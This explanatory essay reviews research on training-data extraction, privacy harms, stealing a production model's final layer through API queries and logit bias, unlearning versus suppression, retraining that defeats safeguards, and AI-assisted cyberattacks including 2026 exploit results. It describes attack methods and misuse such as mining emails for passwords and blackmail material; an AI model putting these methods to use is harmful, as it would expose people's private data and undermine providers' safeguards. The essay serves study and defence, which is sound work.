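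The researchers generated text from OLMo 2 and searched its published training data for the closest match to each output. When they compared the texts character by character, they found almost no memorization in 100,000 outputs. Small differences lowered the similarity score, as with the arithmetic question mentioned earlier, and so did greater length. When they compared meanings instead, they conservatively estimated at least ten times as much reuse.

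The recovered data was also useful for training. A new model trained on about 930,000 extracted examples scored 60.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 61.3 percent for a model trained on the original data. The new model did much worse at following instructions, scoring 50 percent compared with 66 percent.

The method works only on open models. It starts by giving the model the formatting that marks the start of a user's turn, which first appears in training alongside the alignment data. Anyone who runs an open model can supply that formatting directly, but the company behind a closed model adds it automatically. Checking the results also requires published training data, which few developers provide.

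The tenfold figure has a more serious problem than its hand-picked threshold. A high score alone doesn't show whether a math question was memorized or is a new one of a common type. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem more generally in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, arguing that reproducing training text is evidence of memorization only if the model is less likely to reproduce similar text it never trained on.

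An earlier method counted a quotation as memorized if a prompt shorter than the quotation could make a model produce it. The method found such a prompt for a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues showed that it also found one for a remark a basketball player made during the 2026 NBA Finals, even though the model they tested was released in 2023.

Their own test scores a candidate passage by how likely the model is to generate it, then does the same for N similar passages known to be absent from the training data. It then computes

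p = (1 + number of absent passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If none of 999 passages absent from the training data scores as high as the candidate passage, the p-value is 0.001. The researcher claims memorization only if the p-value is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance. On Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5 percent of training passages, but also for about 1.8 percent of passages it had not trained on. About 24 percent of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives. The earlier studies used 50-token passages, so this figure for ten-token passages doesn't undermine them.

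The test can also detect memorization that no attacker could exploit. For some books, it supported a claim of memorization even when the model had only about a 10⁻²⁷ chance of producing a passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore proposed calling a passage extractable only if it passes the test and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries.

### Is memorization the right priority?

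Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argued that research on language models and privacy has concentrated on the wrong danger. Leaked training data is only one of the five kinds of incident they listed. The others are exposure of users' chats by the provider, leaks through AI agents that handle private files, guesses about personal traits from harmless-looking text or photos, and collection of scattered public facts about one person. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool searched obscure web comments and found the name of someone's cat, the kind of detail websites often use in security questions for resetting passwords.

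Mireshghallah and Li also classified 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 92 percent dealt with either memorization or cryptographic protection of users' data, and less than 8 percent with the last three kinds of incident. The 92 percent combines two different fields, so it doesn't show how much of the research concerned memorization alone, and a count of papers can't show which harms are worst.

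In their work on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues argued that repeating public information can still violate privacy if it moves the information out of its original context, as when a chatbot gives one user's phone number to another user. This partly answers the objection, because it makes memorization a more serious problem than if it leaked only secrets, but it doesn't show that memorization deserves so much more attention than agents or profiling. Jagielski's own work extends beyond memorization and includes a paper led by Debenedetti on leaks from the systems around a model.

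### Copying a model

Attackers can also use queries to copy a model. In a 2019 paper on model extraction, published at a conference in 2020, Jagielski and colleagues distinguished two goals an attacker might have, accuracy (matching the true labels) and fidelity (matching the original model, including its mistakes). An attacker who wants a free product needs accuracy, while one who wants to practice attacks on the original needs fidelity. The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, in which the copy and the original give the same output for every possible input.

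The researchers needed only 4,000 queries and a supply of unlabeled images to train a copy that correctly classified 93.3 percent of a standard set of small photographs, compared with 95.8 percent for the original.

Fidelity was harder to achieve by training. On clothing images, copies agreed with the original on 93.4 percent of test images even when the attacker had all of its training data. Fixing the random starting weights and the order of the data raised this only to 93.7 percent, because graphics processors introduce small variations. Randomness in training makes a model hard to copy exactly, and it also helps the model forget its examples.

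Jagielski and colleagues recovered weights without any training for small networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit. A ReLU outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line. If the attacker changes the network's input steadily in one direction, the network's output changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off. From the change in slope at that point, the attacker can work out the unit's incoming weights, apart from their overall sign and scale. After finding every unit and working out the signs, the attacker can solve for the second layer with ordinary algebra. The method requires very precise outputs and doesn't extend to large language models. Later work, such as *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), still uses the paper's categories.

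Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, took a different approach, starting from the model's last layer. Jagielski was one of the fourteen authors. A language model ends its computation with a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The final layer, a matrix W, turns that list into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · (list of h numbers).

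The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand. Every list of scores is a combination of the same h columns of W. If h were 2, any third list would be a weighted sum of the first two, however many tokens the vocabulary had. An attacker can find h by collecting scores for many different prompts and counting how many of the lists are linearly independent, because that count stops growing at h.

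The same calculation recovers W itself, but only up to an unknown h-by-h matrix. Commercial services showed only the probabilities of the top few tokens, but they let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the full list of scores.

Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They recovered the whole final layer of the two oldest for under $20 in total. For the other three, they found only the width and estimated the cost of recovering the whole layer.

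| OpenAI model | Width | Cost to find width | Cost of full final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. A model's width gives a rough idea of its total size, which companies often keep secret. The final layer has no immediate practical use, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) is a theoretical study of when an efficient algorithm could copy a whole model from queries, starting with much simpler kinds of language model.

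The researchers deleted the recovered weights and warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable before publishing. OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing the option to adjust token scores would have been the simplest fix, but developers also use it legitimately, for example to keep a model's output in a required format.

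## Positions on unlearning and AI-assisted cyberattacks

Jagielski's published positions on policy and AI risk come mainly from three papers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) has 37 authors from computer science, law and policy. Jagielski is one of eight first authors, and A. Feder Cooper and Katherine Lee led the project. Ilia Shumailov led *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), a short paper by nine researchers at Google DeepMind. The third paper, on cyberattacks, has eight authors. Jagielski was one of four who proposed it, but its list of contributions doesn't credit him with any of the experiments. His homepage covers only technical work, and he doesn't appear to have given his own views on AI risk, alignment or regulation in any talk, interview or post.

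### Removal and suppression

Machine unlearning began as a response to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which lets people ask a company to delete their personal data. Machine learning researchers often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data, though this is still disputed. Deleting a whole model because of one person's request would be extreme, so researchers looked for ways to remove only that person's data.

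Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" is now used for two different goals. Removal means that the chosen data has no effect on the model's weights. Suppression means that users don't see certain content, whatever the weights contain.

Removing data from a trained model is hard because training spreads the effect of each example across the weights, so a developer can't find one record and delete it. Training a new model without the data guarantees removal, but is often too expensive for a large model. Some methods give the same guarantee with less retraining, but the developer must plan for them before training begins, so they can't help with an existing model such as Llama 3 405B. Others adjust the finished model until it is provably similar to a retrained one, but researchers designed nearly all of these for older kinds of models, such as classifiers.

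Most unlearning methods for generative AI try to suppress information, either by training the model further to steer it away from a topic or by putting a filter around the model. The information may still be in the weights. ChatGPT's chat training, for example, hid memorized text without erasing it.

Even perfect removal of training data doesn't control what a model produces, because models generalize. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, can draw something very like Mickey Mouse. Its training data included no unlicensed copyrighted images of him, but it did include people's own photos from places such as Disney World. To prevent such outputs, the developer might also have to remove images of other cartoon mice, even though nobody had asked for that.

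Bogen and colleagues conclude from these premises that unlearning alone can't guarantee compliance with the law. US courts have no formula for deciding whether two works are too similar under copyright law, so they use judgment, and an image that is legal in a parody may be illegal on a T-shirt. A model's developer also can't control what people do with its outputs. The paper recommends that regulators ask for reasonable efforts instead of perfect results, and that they stop expecting a model that can do "everything but X".

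This is a strong argument against claims of a guarantee, but it is less useful for estimating how much a particular method reduces a particular risk, which only experiments can show.

### A request to delete one person's data

Suppose a woman asks a company to delete her data from a model that handles text and images. The company first has to find the data and decide whether to include family photos, or photos in which she is only in the background. Its search tools will probably miss some of it. The company then retrains the model without the data it found. This may be enough if her complaint was that she never consented to the use of her data.

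Unlearning a person's data may not be enough if she wants to stop people from learning about her through the model. A user could enter her age, address and other public details and ask about her health. The model could then infer a likely condition from what it learned about similar people, all of whom had agreed to the use of their data. Training with differential privacy wouldn't prevent this either, since it limits only what a model reveals through her own records.

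The company could add a filter to block answers about her. But a filter may need a copy of the information it blocks, so the company might have to keep some of the data she asked it to delete. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar compromise for search engines in 2019, when it required Google to hide certain results from users in the EU but didn't necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.

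### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Shumailov and colleagues consider a different use of unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove a dangerous capability from a model. They explicitly exclude privacy requests. Bogen and colleagues later connected the argument to privacy, using an example much like the one about the woman's health.

Their argument depends on in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a new task or idea from its prompt. In their main example, a model has learned that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The developer completely removes the concept of a tiger but leaves "big", "striped" and "cat", because they also apply to other animals. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. The same could happen with a weapon if the model retains enough ordinary chemistry.

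Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need to filter prompts and answers even if unlearning works perfectly. They also expect filters to fail sometimes, such as when a user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. The paper shows that removed knowledge can return, but because it reports no experiments, it doesn't measure how often this happens or how much it would help an attacker.

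### The case for filtering training data

The best evidence for removal comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues dispute that removing a dangerous subject means also removing a great deal of useful knowledge. Bogen and colleagues had pointed out that a model could work out formulas for toxic molecules from high school chemistry, and that deleting high school chemistry would go too far.

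O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Before training, they searched the data for terms linked to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two such terms, about 8 percent of the total. The filtered models did much worse on questions about those threats and scored no better than chance on the harder version of the test. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

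The filtering also withstood tampering, which matters for open models because anyone can retrain them. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best existing safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly failed after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not affect the filtered models. The experiment therefore counts against one of Bogen and colleagues' premises but supports another, that removal and suppression are different.

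It also supports Shumailov and colleagues, because the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

How much this matters depends on what the user still needs from the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the passage with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model adds little. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe but can't follow it until a model explains it. Neither group tested which case is more common.

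The results of *Deep Ignorance* may not generalize far. Its models were small, and its tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make anything. Biological threats may also be unusually easy to filter, because much of the relevant text uses specialist vocabulary. Images of Spider-Man would be harder to filter, because he also appears in photos of Halloween costumes.

### Cheap labor for attackers

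In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (May 2025), Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will change which cyberattacks make money. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a software flaw. The paper uses a simple model of its value to a criminal:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

Skilled human labor is expensive, so criminals usually attack widely used software and treat every victim the same way. In ransomware attacks, for example, they lock each victim's files and demand payment to unlock them.

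Language models could change both parts of the formula. They could lower the cost of finding flaws, which would make little-used software worth attacking. Suppose a program has 1,000 users and an attacker could make $2 from each. If finding a flaw takes $5,000 of expert time, the attacker loses $3,000. If a model finds it for $100, the attacker makes $1,900.

Attackers could also use models to search each victim's messages and photos for what that person would pay most to keep private, which would raise the profit per victim. Mistakes matter less here than in most uses of AI, because if one attack in ten fails, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the income.

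Carlini and colleagues tested several parts of this argument. Many of the tests used emails and recordings from Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001.

| Test | Result | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find passwords in half a million emails | Over 600 found, with precision above 95 percent | $60–$100 |
| Find blackmail material in the same emails | One employee's affair with a coworker | Several thousand dollars |
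| Find incriminating talk in 680 recordings | Three clear cases | Up to $15 |
| Find private financial documents among a million web images | 12 found | About $10,000 |
| Find flaws in 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users | 19 real flaws, three of them serious, and 35 false alarms | $270 |
| Make a $500 transfer on a bank's website | Completed, in a simulated attack | $3 |

A conventional tool found about half as many passwords, with precision below 70 percent, but it cost $1.50. The more expensive search would pay off if each password were worth more than 40 cents, assuming that a person could remove the errors for free. That figure is doubtful today, because people emailed passwords more often in Enron's time. The bank transfer wouldn't have worked either, since the bank requires a second confirmation before paying a new recipient.

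The extensions are the closest test of the claim about little-used software. Each of the three serious flaws cost $90 in computing to find, but people still had to check all 54 reports. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for a flaw of the same general type. A flaw in a program with a few hundred users would be worth much less to an attacker, so the authors judged that this attack wasn't yet profitable.

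Jagielski and his coauthors concluded that all their attacks were probably too expensive for now. They expected this to change soon, because the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. That drop is good evidence about costs, but the paper has almost no evidence about what attackers would earn. It doesn't estimate how many blackmail victims would pay, or how much.

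The paper calls for layered defenses, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces others. Some current defenses would lose their value. For example, software that watches for the sudden encryption of files won't detect malware that only reads them. Carlini and colleagues suggest looking instead for programs that search a device for personal data or run a language model on it. Companies that sell access to models could also watch for criminal use, but this wouldn't stop attackers who run open models themselves.

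### The forecast and the evidence from 2026

According to the paper, models in May 2025 weren't yet good at finding new flaws in popular software and couldn't build exploits for the flaws they found in the browser extensions. Within a year, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do both. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Jagielski didn't co-write that report.

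The largest improvement was in building exploits. Given known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. In another test, Mythos Preview used a known flaw in Linux to gain full control of the machine in half a day, for less than $1,000.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen public and private benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

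The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organizations, newly recorded serious flaws in May 2026 were 262 percent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may partly reflect extra spending on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered. Those advantages would reduce the human checking that made the browser extension test cost more than its $270 bill.

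A model that can build an exploit can't necessarily carry out a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, which covered the same tests, reported that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

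In the 2026 results, layered defenses kept Mythos Preview from exploiting the remotely triggerable flaws it found in the Linux kernel, even after several thousand scans. But Anthropic's researchers warned that defenses that only make an attack tedious may become much weaker, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They expected defenses that block an attack outright to hold up better.

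None of this directly tests the 2025 paper's claim about profits. Anthropic's prices are for computing, and its most prominent targets were among the most widely used programs, while the paper's claim concerns little-used ones. A search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw. That may be cheap for a defender protecting a whole operating system, but it is far too much for a criminal who hopes to make $2 from each of 1,000 users. The Anthropic and Epoch AI reports also don't cover tailored blackmail, which depends on reading victims' files and getting them to pay.
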